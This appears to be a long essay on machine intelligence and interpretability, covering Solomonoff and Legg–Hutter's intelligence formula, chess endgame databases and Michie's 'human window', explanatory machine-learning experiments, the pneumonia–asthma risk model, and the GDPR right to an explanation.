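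According to Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, Ray Solomonoff stressed that machine intelligence did not need to emulate human intelligence and probably would not. Yet his own papers often compare machines to people. He likened his system to an infant that starts with built-in expectations and adds to them through experience, and said that it seemed to acquire skills as people do. The two views are compatible if a machine can be taught as people are and still end up with a different kind of intelligence.

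For decades most AI researchers preferred explicit rules. Solomonoff remembered that the American Association for Artificial Intelligence voted in about 1984 that probability was irrelevant to the field. He gave a paper at a protest workshop the next year. The workshop's programme, which Grace Solomonoff quotes, describes a panel discussion at which everyone but Judea Pearl thought probability misguided or inadequate.

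In July 2006 Solomonoff returned to Dartmouth for the fiftieth anniversary and spoke on "Machine Learning – Past and Future". In the abstract, included in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*, he criticised several popular learning methods, including the neural networks of the time, for not using recursion, in which a procedure calls itself. He argued that this "severely limits their power". He added that he would be very surprised if the singularity, the point at which AI speeds up its own progress beyond prediction, took as long as twenty years.

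### Intelligence in one formula

Solomonoff's theory covers prediction, but an intelligent being also has to act. Marcus Hutter, who had extended the theorem about errors to more general cases, added a theory of action. In 2007 he and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They wrote this as

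Υ(*π*) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*(*π*, *μ*).

Here *π* is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate. In each one the agent acts, and the environment sends back observations and rewards. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the length of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simple environments count for more.

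Suppose there were only two environments, with shortest programs of 3 and 5 bits. An agent that earns the full reward in the simpler one and nothing in the other scores 1/8 = 0.125. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simpler one and 0.9 in the other scores 0.1 + 0.028 = 0.128. The second agent is rated slightly more intelligent because it does well in both environments.

The formula counts only the actions an agent chooses, so the agent's score doesn't depend on whether anyone can follow how it chose them. A student can learn what Legg and Hutter's formula means in an afternoon, yet as a theory of intelligence it applies equally to machines that people cannot understand. The highest score belongs to AIXI, an imaginary agent devised by Hutter. AIXI predicts with a weighted sum like Solomonoff's and picks the action with the greatest expected reward, but it is also incomputable.

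Block's objection to performance definitions applies here too, since a big enough list of stored responses could score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Legg and Hutter accepted that their definition depends only on what an agent does, and they could give Copeland's reply that nobody could build such a list.

Wang defines intelligence as a way of coping with shortages of time and memory, which excludes AIXI because it never runs short of either. One can answer that ability and efficiency are separate properties, like a car's top speed and its fuel consumption, but this is less convincing for living creatures and real computers, which always have to decide before they have considered everything. The formula leaves this out because its environments don't change until the agent acts.

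Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because *K* can't be computed in general. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness approximated it by running several learning agents in environments made from short random programs. The agents that researchers considered more capable generally scored higher. This shows that a usable test is possible, at least for simple agents.

The most damaging objection is that a program's length depends on the computer used to measure it. A program may be short on one universal computer and long on another, because one of them has a useful instruction built in. Solomonoff had already met this problem in prediction and welcomed it, because choosing the computer lets a statistician put in what she already knows, as an experienced doctor draws on years of patients as well as on the textbook. If she chooses badly, her predictions start out poor but are eventually corrected as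 she gets more data.

When the aim is to measure intelligence, nothing corrects a bad choice of computer. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that any agent a computer can run will score close to the maximum under one choice of computer and close to the minimum under another. Even an AIXI designed around one computer can score near the bottom when a different one sets the weights. Defenders of the formula can insist on a simple computer with nothing special built in, but they would first have to agree on which computers are simple. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint that any single scale of intelligence depends on arbitrary weights therefore applies to this one too.

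## Chess endgame databases and Michie's case for comprehensible machines

At a computing conference in Toronto in 1977, Kenneth Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented a program that played a single chess ending, king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen can force a win from nearly every position, and masters can ordinarily do so against any human opponent. Thompson invited two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, to play the queen's side against his program. *The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) reports that the two men tried many times and could not win, although every position they faced was winning.

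During these games, the program looked up each move in a table of all four million positions instead of searching ahead. Players learn never to separate the king from the rook in this ending, because the rook seems to need the king's protection. Thompson's program kept separating them, and the masters could not exploit this. They wanted to know its strategy, but Thompson could only answer that the move was in the table.

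### Working backwards from checkmate

A computer builds such a table, called an endgame database, by working backward from the end of the game. It first finds every position that is checkmate, then the positions that lead to those, and so on. Here are four entries for king and rook against king, where White has the rook. The letter in a square's name gives its column and the number gives its row.

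| Step | To move | White king | White rook | Black king | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Black | b6 | c8 | a8 | Checkmate |
| 1 | White | b6 | c1 | a8 | Wins in 1: rook to c8 |
| 2 | Black | b6 | c1 | b8 | Loses in 1: king must go to a8 |
| 3 | White | a6 | c1 | b8 | Wins in 2: king to b6 |

White wins if at least one move leads to a lost position for Black, but Black loses only if every legal move leads to a won position for White. With Black's king on b8 and White's on b6, the white pieces guard every square the black king could reach except a8, so it has to go there, and the rook mates it. The computer keeps adding entries until there are no more to add. The remaining positions are draws, because neither side can force a win from them. If a move captures a piece, the computer takes the result from the table for the smaller ending.

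The database plays perfectly because each entry follows from entries that are already correct, with White choosing the shortest win and Black the longest resistance. Building it requires no ideas about how to win, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. People can therefore understand how the computer made the table and be confident that a move is correct, yet have no explanation of the move except a huge tree of possible replies.

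A programming mistake could still introduce errors into the table. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) wrote in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* that the only check they knew was to build a second database from scratch and compare the two.

### Two bishops against a knight

For more than a century, chess players generally regarded king and two bishops against king and knight as a draw if the defender could reach a fortress that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had published in 1851. In 1983 Thompson's database showed that the bishops generally win, even against the fortress, though the win can take up to 66 moves. A player may claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so some of these wins would not count in a tournament.

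Computers have since found much longer wins. In 2012 researchers at Moscow State University completed tables for almost every ending with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. The longest win in them is a mate in 549 moves.

John Roycroft, whom Michie and Hayes-Michie call the world's foremost endgame scholar, tried to master the ending of two bishops against a knight. After he had studied it, researchers tested his play and concluded that he could not master all of it but had achieved "at least partial mastery". This test of one man on one ending is weak evidence of what a group of experts might have learned in ten years. But Roycroft had more experience of such positions than almost anyone, and a computer already stored the correct answer to every one of them.

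Michie and Hayes-Michie then studied an ending they thought even harder, two bishops against a queen, which has about a hundred million positions. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest winning lines in the database and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked that their comments not be used publicly. Michie and Hayes-Michie suspected that the problem's complexity had awed the others. The lack of replies is weak evidence of that, since the ten may have been too busy to respond, but the three who replied evidently had little confidence in their comments.

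### The human window

Donald Michie had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking and later led research on machine intelligence at Edinburgh. He took the masters' embarrassment in Toronto as a warning. He thought engineers should build only programs that people could follow, even if those programs were slower or weaker. He and Johnston wrote that machines kept getting cheaper relative to people.

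They described the problem as a choice between memory and calculation. A table relies on memory, and it gives the recommended move without any reason for it. A program that searches through all the possible continuations relies on calculation. It can print its whole search, but the printout may contain a million positions. By Michie and Johnston's figures, a person can make about 18 mental discriminations a second. Even at one per position, she would have to read for more than fifteen hours to find out why the program had made one move.

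Michie called the narrow range between these extremes the human window. A program in this range uses amounts of memory and calculation that a person could also manage, and it holds its knowledge as concepts that people already have. Michie and Johnston did not think that a friendlier display could make a program understandable if the program itself worked in some other way. They compared adding such a display to handing out telescopes in Dover to people who want to look at the Eiffel Tower.

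Michie and Johnston wanted machines to be comprehensible mainly because of what could happen in emergencies. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania malfunctioned in 1979, between 100 and 200 alarms went off within minutes. A presidential commission found that the operators had turned a containable problem into a serious accident because they were confused. Michie and Johnston feared the same could happen in air traffic control and air defence. They wrote that an officer must be able to ask the system for its reasons before he acts on a warning of twenty Russian missiles.

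But an engineer with enough time could have explained each of the reactor's alarms, so they were not opaque in the way that Thompson's table was. The accident is a good argument for requiring displays to suit human eyes and attention, which is a more modest demand than requiring programs to think like people.

Their example of a Dutch steel mill is more relevant. In 1975 the Hoogovens company installed a highly automated mill, and output fell. The operators did not fully understand the theory behind the controlling program, so they stood back, sometimes left the controls unattended, and stepped in too late when something was clearly going wrong. Even here the program was only part of the problem, because the builders had also enclosed the steel strip, so the operators could no longer see it.

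Michie and Johnston also worried about what would happen to human knowledge. They retold Plato's story of the king who rejects the invention of writing because people who rely on it will stop using their memories and mistake written words for wisdom. A giant table of questions and answers might have the same effect. A chemist who asks why a certain pattern indicates a certain compound would learn only that the table pairs the two. They thought that if this trend went unchecked, people might end up living in automated cities like fleas on dogs.

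Michie and Johnston's comparison with writing is less gloomy than they intended. Writing may have weakened people's memories, but it also let them build on what others had worked out centuries before. Michie and Johnston partly conceded this when they wrote that frustrated chemists might be goaded into inventing new theories to explain their tables. Whether a table damages understanding probably depends on whether anyone still has a reason to seek explanations once the answers can be looked up.

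Most of this argument concerns what people should rely on, and Michie and Johnston accepted black boxes for simpler jobs such as scheduling. In one passage, however, they tied explanation to intelligence itself, arguing that a written text that could explain its own contents would in a sense understand them and so show intelligence. They also described people as more intelligent than machines, and machines as merely "cleverer".

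Human experts are a problem for this view. Like the players who advised Samuel, most experts cannot describe their own reasoning, according to Shapiro's *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (1983). Shapiro wrote that a chemical company hires a specialist to interpret spectra, not to explain how he does it. If intelligence required the ability to explain one's reasoning, many experts would not count as intelligent in their own fields.

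### Turning a table into rules

Long before Toronto, Michie (1973) had suggested in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* that a stored table should list kinds of position instead of individual positions. A program would then recognise the kind of position and take the action that goes with it. Alen Shapiro, who worked on one of Michie's projects at Edinburgh, looked for a way to produce such lists.

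He used ID3, a program by Ross Quinlan that turns examples into a tree of questions. Shapiro illustrates it with the decision whether to use an umbrella. If the weather is dry or blustery, the answer is no. If it is wet, the next question is whether you are sheltered, and if you are not, whether you are already soaked. Only someone who is out in the rain and still dry should use one. ID3 builds a tree from a few examples, looks for others that the tree gets wrong, adds some of them to the set, and builds a new tree, repeating this until it finds no exceptions.

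Shapiro's hardest problem was an ending in which White has a king and a pawn one step from promotion, and Black has a king and a rook. There are 209,718 legal positions with White to move, and a decision tree had to classify each one as a win for White or not. Shapiro described each position by the answers to 36 questions, such as whether White can safely capture the rook. ID3 produced trees that classified every position correctly but had about 96 nodes on average, and Shapiro judged them incomprehensible.

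He got a better result by first splitting the problem into nine smaller ones, with the help of the chess master Danny Kopec, and then having the program learn a short tree for each. One of these problems is whether Black can profit from a check by reaching the square where the pawn promotes. The answer is no if Black's king is in the way of his own rook. Otherwise it is yes if any of four conditions holds, one being that White's king has too many squares to guard. Those five conditions are enough to determine the answer for 30,714 positions.

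This "structured induction" also classified every position correctly, and needed only 61 examples. When Shapiro gave ID3 the same 61 examples without dividing the problem into smaller ones, its trees were right about 72% of the time, against roughly 62% for guessing in proportion to the number of won positions. The unreadable trees took about 15% less computation to run than the readable version.

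The two programs gave the same answer to every question, and both worked through a series of yes-or-no tests. People could follow one of them because its tests were grouped in a way that made sense to a chess player. If intelligence had to be understandable, only that program could be intelligent, even though Shapiro had merely rearranged the same kind of work. A simpler description is that he found a better way to write the knowledge down.

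The method has two limits. Shapiro rated the resulting rules "poor", "good" or "excellent" for human understanding by judging the rules themselves, without measuring how well readers understood them. The method also needs a person to divide up the problem, which is impossible if no expert understands it well enough, as seemed true of two bishops against a queen. Michie and Hayes-Michie therefore wanted programs that could invent the intermediate concepts themselves. Their colleague Stephen Muggleton wrote two, DUCE and CIGOL, which they considered the first full success at this.

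### Block's table and Searle's room

The list-searching machine that Block described in 1981 works like an endgame database for conversation. Suppose an intelligence test lasts an hour. The programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in that time and keep those in which the machine's half is sensible. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and sends the next line. The machine could discuss anything, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster.

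Thompson's program was a small, real machine of this kind, and it outplayed two masters in the one ending it covered. Any spectator would have credited a person who defended so well with deep insight, but few people would say the same of a program that only looks up positions in a list. Block attributed his own machine's good answers to the intelligence of its programmers. That would not explain Thompson's table, because Thompson did not know the moves either. They came from a long calculation that required no chess skill.

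The database is therefore good evidence that a process without intelligence can perform excellently at one task. It does not refute performance definitions of intelligence, which usually require success at a wide range of tasks. Thompson's program had nothing to look up if the position had one extra pawn, whereas Block's argument requires a table that covers everything a person might talk about.

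John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, resembles Block's machine. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching some of the symbols with others. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes symbols out, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Since a computer also just follows rules for handling symbols, Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Many critics replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper, not to the man alone. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and follow them in his head, and would still not know what any of the symbols meant.

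van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, replace Searle's rules with a library that holds a suitable reply to every message, which makes the room a copy of Block's machine. They then ask how big the library would be. They allow 50 words for each message together with the state of the conversation so far, and a vocabulary of only 1,024 words. That gives 1024<sup>50</sup> = 2<sup>500</sup> possible texts, though most are nonsense. They assume that three quarters of any text is redundant, meaning roughly that a reader could work it out from the rest, and conclude that 2<sup>498</sup> texts remain.

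This last step is a mistake, because redundancy divides the information in each text by four, not the number of texts. Each text would have 125 bits of information instead of 500, which leaves about 2<sup>125</sup> texts, or 4 × 10<sup>37</sup>. Their conclusion still holds, since even for 50 words the library would need about 10<sup>31</sup> times as many entries as Thompson's table. For 200 words, which two people can type in a few minutes, the number of texts is again 2<sup>500</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

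No machine like Block's will ever take Turing's test, so, as Copeland argued, Block's example does not prevent the test from providing evidence of intelligence in actual machines. This reply does not address Block's claim about what "intelligence" means. Block had made a similar calculation himself, and thought his claim required only that his machine be logically possible. The reply also does not answer Searle, who never said that his rules were a list of replies and meant his argument to apply to any program, including one small enough to exist.

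Neither argument supports the comprehensibility requirement. These are probably the two best-known cases in which philosophers deny that a machine has a mind, and both machines are easy to understand. Anyone can grasp how Block's machine works in a minute, and Searle, in his room, understands every instruction he follows. Block objects to the kind of process the machine uses. If its conversations were stored in an unbreakable code, the machine would be opaque, but Block would still consider it unintelligent.

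### Paying for memory and time

van Emden and Vellino also tried to show that concepts save money. They compared four ways of programming the queen-against-rook ending:

- a table of positions and moves, which needs the most memory and almost no calculation;
- a search through the whole game, which needs a tiny program and the most calculation;
- rules that match kinds of position with moves;
- rules that match kinds of position with a smaller goal, followed by a short search for a way to reach it.

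A person could look up moves in the table but would not see the point of them. She could check that the search program was correct, since it contains little more than the rules of chess, but could not carry out the search in her head. Van Emden and Vellino described the human window as the overlap between programs that people can understand and programs that people can carry out. Programs with rules and goals can fall inside it. They argued that if memory and processing both cost money, the cheapest program will usually also be a mixture of this sort, because the table wastes memory and the search wastes processing.

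Their own examples weaken the link between economical programs and comprehensible ones. They admitted that any computer on sale could hold the whole queen-against-rook table, so nobody would save money by replacing it. The full game has about 10<sup>50</sup> positions, too many for any table, and the grandmaster-strength programs of the time did mix stored knowledge with search, but they could not explain their moves to a grandmaster. Computers and brains both have to economise, but a computer can examine millions of positions in the time a person needs for a few, so the best balance of knowledge and search for one may be no use to the other.

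At the end of the paper they go further than Michie. They write that the requirement that people be able to understand a program and carry it out "offers an operational definition of intelligence". This is close to the comprehensibility requirement, though they say only that some programs which meet it can count as intelligent, and do not rule out the rest. Even that seems too generous, since long division and a junk mail filter with three weights are both easy to understand and to work through by hand.

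### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

In 1988 Michie proposed three standards for a program that learns, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) restates. A weak learner uses data to get better at its task. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner can teach its result to people, who then do better than people who studied only the data. Testing for this requires an experiment with human subjects. A filter with ten billion weights meets the weak standard, and Shapiro's trees met the strong one.

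Muggleton and colleagues carried out the first in 2018. They needed a measurable definition of comprehensibility, which *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) reports. A rule's comprehensibility for a group of people is the average accuracy with which they classify new cases after studying the rule briefly and then putting it away. In the experiment, people could not reliably work out a certain relation from examples alone, but when given a definition that a program had learned, they could apply it to new cases.

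The next study tested whether an explanation could also do damage. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, defined the effect of an explanation as

*E* = *C*<sub>ex</sub> − *C*,

where *C*<sub>ex</sub> is the average accuracy of people who study the explanation and *C* that of people who learn without it. If the first group scored 72% and the second 60%, the effect would be 12 percentage points. If *E* is negative, the explanation has done harm.

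They began with noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect, probably because most adults already played it well. So they disguised it as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories and win by holding all three on one island or three with the same resource. These winning combinations match the lines of a noughts-and-crosses board, but few people notice. A program learned rules for winning in one, two and three moves, and the researchers turned these rules into short texts and pictures.

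The rule for winning in two moves is to make two threats at once while the opponent has none, since the opponent can block only one. The rule for three moves is to make a single threat that forces a block, after which the two-move rule applies. The three-move rule has seven clauses when written out in full.

The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online whose first scores were middling. Half saw the explanations while they practised, and the other half saw only the right answers. For wins in two moves, the explanations helped (*p* = 0.028). For wins in one move, they made no difference, presumably because seeing the win is as easy as applying the rule. For wins in three moves, people got worse after studying the explanation (*p* = 0.005).

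Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window", which turns Michie's idea into two limits. A rule must be short enough for people to take in, and applying it must be less work than solving the problem without it. They estimated the first limit from how participants described their strategies, which suggested that the online group could handle about two clauses and a group of students about four. These estimates fit the results, but they came from the same experiments they are meant to explain, and the student group had only thirteen members. A better test would fix the limit in advance and predict which explanations will fail.

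Even so, the harm is striking because the rule for three moves was correct and explicit, and a person with a pencil and enough time could have followed it. So a machine can meet Michie's strong standard and still leave its readers worse off than if they had received no explanation.

The result is also a problem for any definition of "intelligence" that requires comprehensibility. One program learned all three rules in the same way and for the same game, so it would be strange to call it intelligent when it wins in two moves but not when it wins in three.

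Later studies tried to teach harder things. In one, people who received machine-learned explanations in stages rediscovered merge sort, an efficient way to sort a list. But *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) warned that some ways of teaching might hinder people on complex tasks and lead them to more laborious methods.

In all these experiments, researchers had designed the wording by hand. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried using language models instead. The lesson was how to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible, by always choosing the test that comes closest to halving the remaining possible faults. One program learned the strategy, and several language models explained it in plain English. Three models, two of which had also written some of the explanations, then graded them. The researchers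 checked the best-rated texts for errors before using them.

They then divided 144 people into three groups. Forty learned from practice alone, 62 also read the models' explanations, and 42 read short ones by an expert. The groups did not differ significantly on circuits, or on two related problems about blocked water pipes and finding a number in a list. Among people who had started well, the expert's explanations did help with circuits, but the models' still did not. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result is tentative and needs follow-up.

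The grades are more worrying, because the models that served as judges scored the machine-written explanations higher than the hand-made ones from the earlier studies, which had taught people something. Their scores rose with depth and detail, and they did not mark an explanation down when following it took more work than solving the problem. The language models dated from early 2025 or before, and later ones may well write better lessons, but another model's rating of a lesson's clarity can't show whether they do.

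*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that ultra-strong learning should be a central aim for machines that do research. This is reasonable if people are to keep understanding the science that machines produce. But it would be an unfair measure of the machine, because a lesson can fail because of the teacher, the pupil or the subject. In Toronto, Berliner and Day learned very little from Thompson's table, even though every move it made was correct.

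## A pneumonia model and the right to an explanation

Michie wanted engineers to choose programs that people could follow, even if those programs were weaker. In the mid-1990s, medical researchers in the United States faced that choice. They wanted to predict which people with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked on the project, later co-wrote *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which reports that the most accurate models were neural networks, but that the researchers decided not to use them on patients.

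They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They compared the neural network with logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted features, much as the junk mail filter does. On one set of patients, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77. On a second set, the network led by only about 0.02.

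The researchers became wary of the network because of another program, which learned rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

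Suppose 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die at home but only 5% die in intensive care, while 11% of other patients die. A model trained on the records will learn that asthmatics are at lower risk. If a hospital then uses the model to decide whom to send home, it will send home the patients who most need hospital care.

The researchers were sure that the network had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the data. They rejected the network because they could not tell what else might need correcting. For example, if pregnant women had also received extra care, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

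They could have looked for such faults without understanding the network, by changing "asthma" from yes to no in a patient's record, running the network again and comparing the results. But the effect of one feature may depend on the others, and the 46 features in the second set of records form 1,035 pairs. Such a test therefore works best for someone who already suspects a particular fault.

More testing on old records would not have helped, because the asthmatics in those records had received intensive care too. A model that correctly treated asthma as dangerous would probably have scored slightly worse.

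### A model that doctors could edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second set of records, which covered 14,199 patients. They used a generalised additive model, which gives each feature its own graph and adds up the results:

log odds of death = *β*<sub>0</sub> + Σ *f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*<sub>*j*</sub>) + Σ *f*<sub>*ij*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *x*<sub>*j*</sub>).

Here *β*<sub>0</sub> is a starting value for the average patient. Each *f*<sub>*j*</sub> is a curve that turns one feature, such as age, into a number of points. Each *f*<sub>*ij*</sub> does the same for a pair of features, and a person can view it as a coloured map. The pneumonia model had 46 single features and ten pairs. The log odds are another way of writing a probability, and each added point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7.

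Take a patient of 86 with a temperature above 41.5°C. The starting value is about −2.2. The patient's age adds 0.35 and the fever adds about 1, for a total of −0.85, or a 30% risk of death. Suppose the patient also has asthma, the model has learned to subtract 0.3 points for it (an invented figure), and nothing else changes the score. A doctor who sees the asthma graph can remove it or redraw it:

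| Asthma graph | Points for asthma | Total | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| As learned | −0.3 | −1.15 | 24% |
| Removed | 0 | −0.85 | 30% |
| Redrawn | +0.3 | −0.55 | 37% |

The new model had learned that asthma lowers the risk, and its graph showed this clearly. It had also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

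The graphs alone do not show which patterns are faults. The asthma graph looked wrong because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous. The risk predicted by the model also jumped at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested that the first jump might be related to retirement, but found the second harder to explain. They warned that the model describes correlations, and that adding or removing other features would change some of its graphs.

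The model was at least as accurate as the opaque methods they compared it with:

| Method | Can people read it? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single features only | Yes | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 |

The table leaves out the old neural network, which would score roughly 0.86 if it kept its earlier lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression. An abstract for a 2017 talk, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, confirms that the readable model matched the best of the old networks on these records. But the network had led only narrowly on these records, and Caruana and colleagues give no result for the new model on the other set, where the network had led by 0.09.

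### Prediction without a readable model

The statistician Leo Breiman, who devised random forests, had made the best-known case for putting prediction first. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described two cultures among statisticians. Some assume that a particular kind of random process produced their data, while others treat the process as unknown and look for an algorithm that predicts well. Breiman thought his profession's almost exclusive commitment to the first approach had led to irrelevant theory and questionable conclusions, and he wanted statisticians to use a wider range of tools.

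He had a good point that when a simple, readable formula fits the patients badly, a doctor who studies it learns about the formula rather than the patients. But in the pneumonia case accurate prediction was not enough, because the hospital needed to know what would happen if it treated patients differently.

In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020), Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, raised a related objection. He recalled thinking in 2001 that Breiman was trying to separate models that describe data from models of the process that generates them. He was unhappy with Breiman's emphasis on prediction. The distinction matters for asthmatics because a model can correctly predict their deaths under the usual care and still mislead a doctor who plans to withhold that care. A readable model has the same problem until someone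 edits it.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further than Caruana and objected to the common practice of using a second program to explain a black box. If the second program matched the black box in every case, people could use it alone. Otherwise, it sometimes gives the wrong reason, and a patient cannot tell whether hers is one of those cases. Rudin wanted people to build models that were readable from the start.

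This advice would mean giving up accuracy if readable models were always less accurate, but Rudin denied that they had to be. She drew on Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman took this as a warning against trusting an explanation based on any single model. Rudin argued that if there are many good models, at least one is probably readable. The pneumonia records are a good example, since all five scores lie within 0.015 of one another.

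*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) applies the argument only to high-stakes decisions, and accepts that researchers developed machine learning mainly for low-stakes ones, such as reading handwriting and choosing advertisements. It questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. In one of its examples, Google replaced the government's air quality index with another company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires. But the paper counts a model as a black box if it is either secret or too complicated to follow, and a secret model may be readable once it is published.

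Rudin's argument works best when the features already mean something to people. The pneumonia records included findings from chest X-rays, such as "lung collapse", but someone had to read each X-ray and record them. A program that starts from the X-ray itself receives only the brightness of each point, and a doctor would learn nothing from a graph for each point. Rudin thought readable models could replace black boxes for images too, but the designer of such a model has to find meaningful features as well as a readable way to combine them.

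### Medicines that nobody can explain

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued that critics of black boxes held machines to a stricter standard than medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not know why lithium steadies moods. Explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, on the plausible theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London thought that where people know little about causes, they should care most about tested accuracy. If simpler models were less accurate, he argued, a general preference for them would lead to more deaths.

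London also argued that the network in the asthma case had correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, as its makers had trained it to do. In his view, the mistake was planning to use it to decide who could safely do without that care. He wanted regulators to limit each system to the tasks it had been tested for, and he wanted trials comparing its effects on patients with those of ordinary practice.

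The comparison with aspirin supports opaque models only after they have passed randomised trials. In a drug trial of this kind, researchers randomly choose which patients receive the drug, then compare them with the rest to see what difference it makes. A model's AUC on old records involves no such comparison. A trial of the pneumonia network might well have revealed the asthma problem, but perhaps only after a hospital had sent some asthmatics home. Researchers found the problem by reading the rule, without risking anyone's life.

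Caruana (2017) drew a stricter conclusion in a talk. He imagined a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, and said it would still be unsafe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it. This seems too strict as a rule for every medical model. If a good trial showed that an opaque model saved more lives than a readable one, withholding it from patients would be hard to justify. Before any trial, though, reading a model is an easy way to find faults that tests on old records would miss.

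London also pointed out that a doctor's judgement depends on associations in the brain that other people cannot inspect. Neither he nor Caruana argues that opacity makes a doctor or a network less intelligent. The researchers rejected the network because they thought it might harm patients, though they considered it the best predictor they had.

### What "interpretable" means

People on both sides of this dispute use "interpretable" to mean different things. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton complained that many papers called their models interpretable without explaining the term. He separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from explanations that people produce after the model has given its answer. According to *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019), some researchers call a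 system interpretable only if its internal procedure is clear. They point out that a system can justify its output without making that procedure clear to the user.

Lipton also questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. A model is transparent in the strictest sense if a person could use the model and a patient's data to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A second model by Caruana and colleagues, which predicts hospital readmission within 30 days, fails this test because it has 4,456 terms. At ten seconds a term, a doctor would need more than twelve hours to check one prediction. Caruana and colleagues therefore examined only the six most important terms for each of three patients.

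They could reply that a doctor rarely needs all the terms, because usually fewer than a hundred matter for any one patient. This is reasonable, and it means a doctor can understand why the model gave an output without understanding everything it has learned. Nobody could learn this from a single weight in a large neural network. But a fault like the asthma rule could go unnoticed among thousands of terms if it affected few patients, so the larger model offers less of the protection that made the pneumonia model attractive.

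Lipton's distinction also weakens one defence of human experts. A surgeon can give reasons for operating, but she may have worked them out after deciding. If such reasons make a person interpretable, some explanations of neural networks should make the networks interpretable too. Otherwise, most human decisions are not interpretable either. The surgeon's reasons can still be useful, because another doctor can check them.

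This does not settle whether explanations help doctors. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review, found a compelling case against opaque programs that act on their own, but not against all opaque medical AI. It reviewed the arguments on both sides and did not test doctors.

A useful experiment would compare doctors who see only a program's advice with doctors who also see an explanation, and would include cases where the advice is wrong. An explanation might help a doctor spot bad advice, or it might make that advice more persuasive. In Ai and colleagues' experiments with the Island Game, a correct explanation made some players worse, which is a reason for caution. But those players were learning to solve problems alone, so the results are weak evidence about doctors who can consult a machine throughout.

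### A ten-euro telephone contract

People in the European Union have some legal right to an explanation even if it does not make decisions more accurate. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Companies may make such decisions if, for example, a contract requires it or the person consents. The person can then ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. They are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation's preamble mentions an explanation of the decision, but the articles that grant these rights do not, so lawyers long disagreed about whether anyone had a right to one.

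The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of that disagreement in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. Yet the information it sent her showed that she had very good credit.

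An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the data about her, and the value the formula gave to each item. He also wanted the company to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that this information was true.

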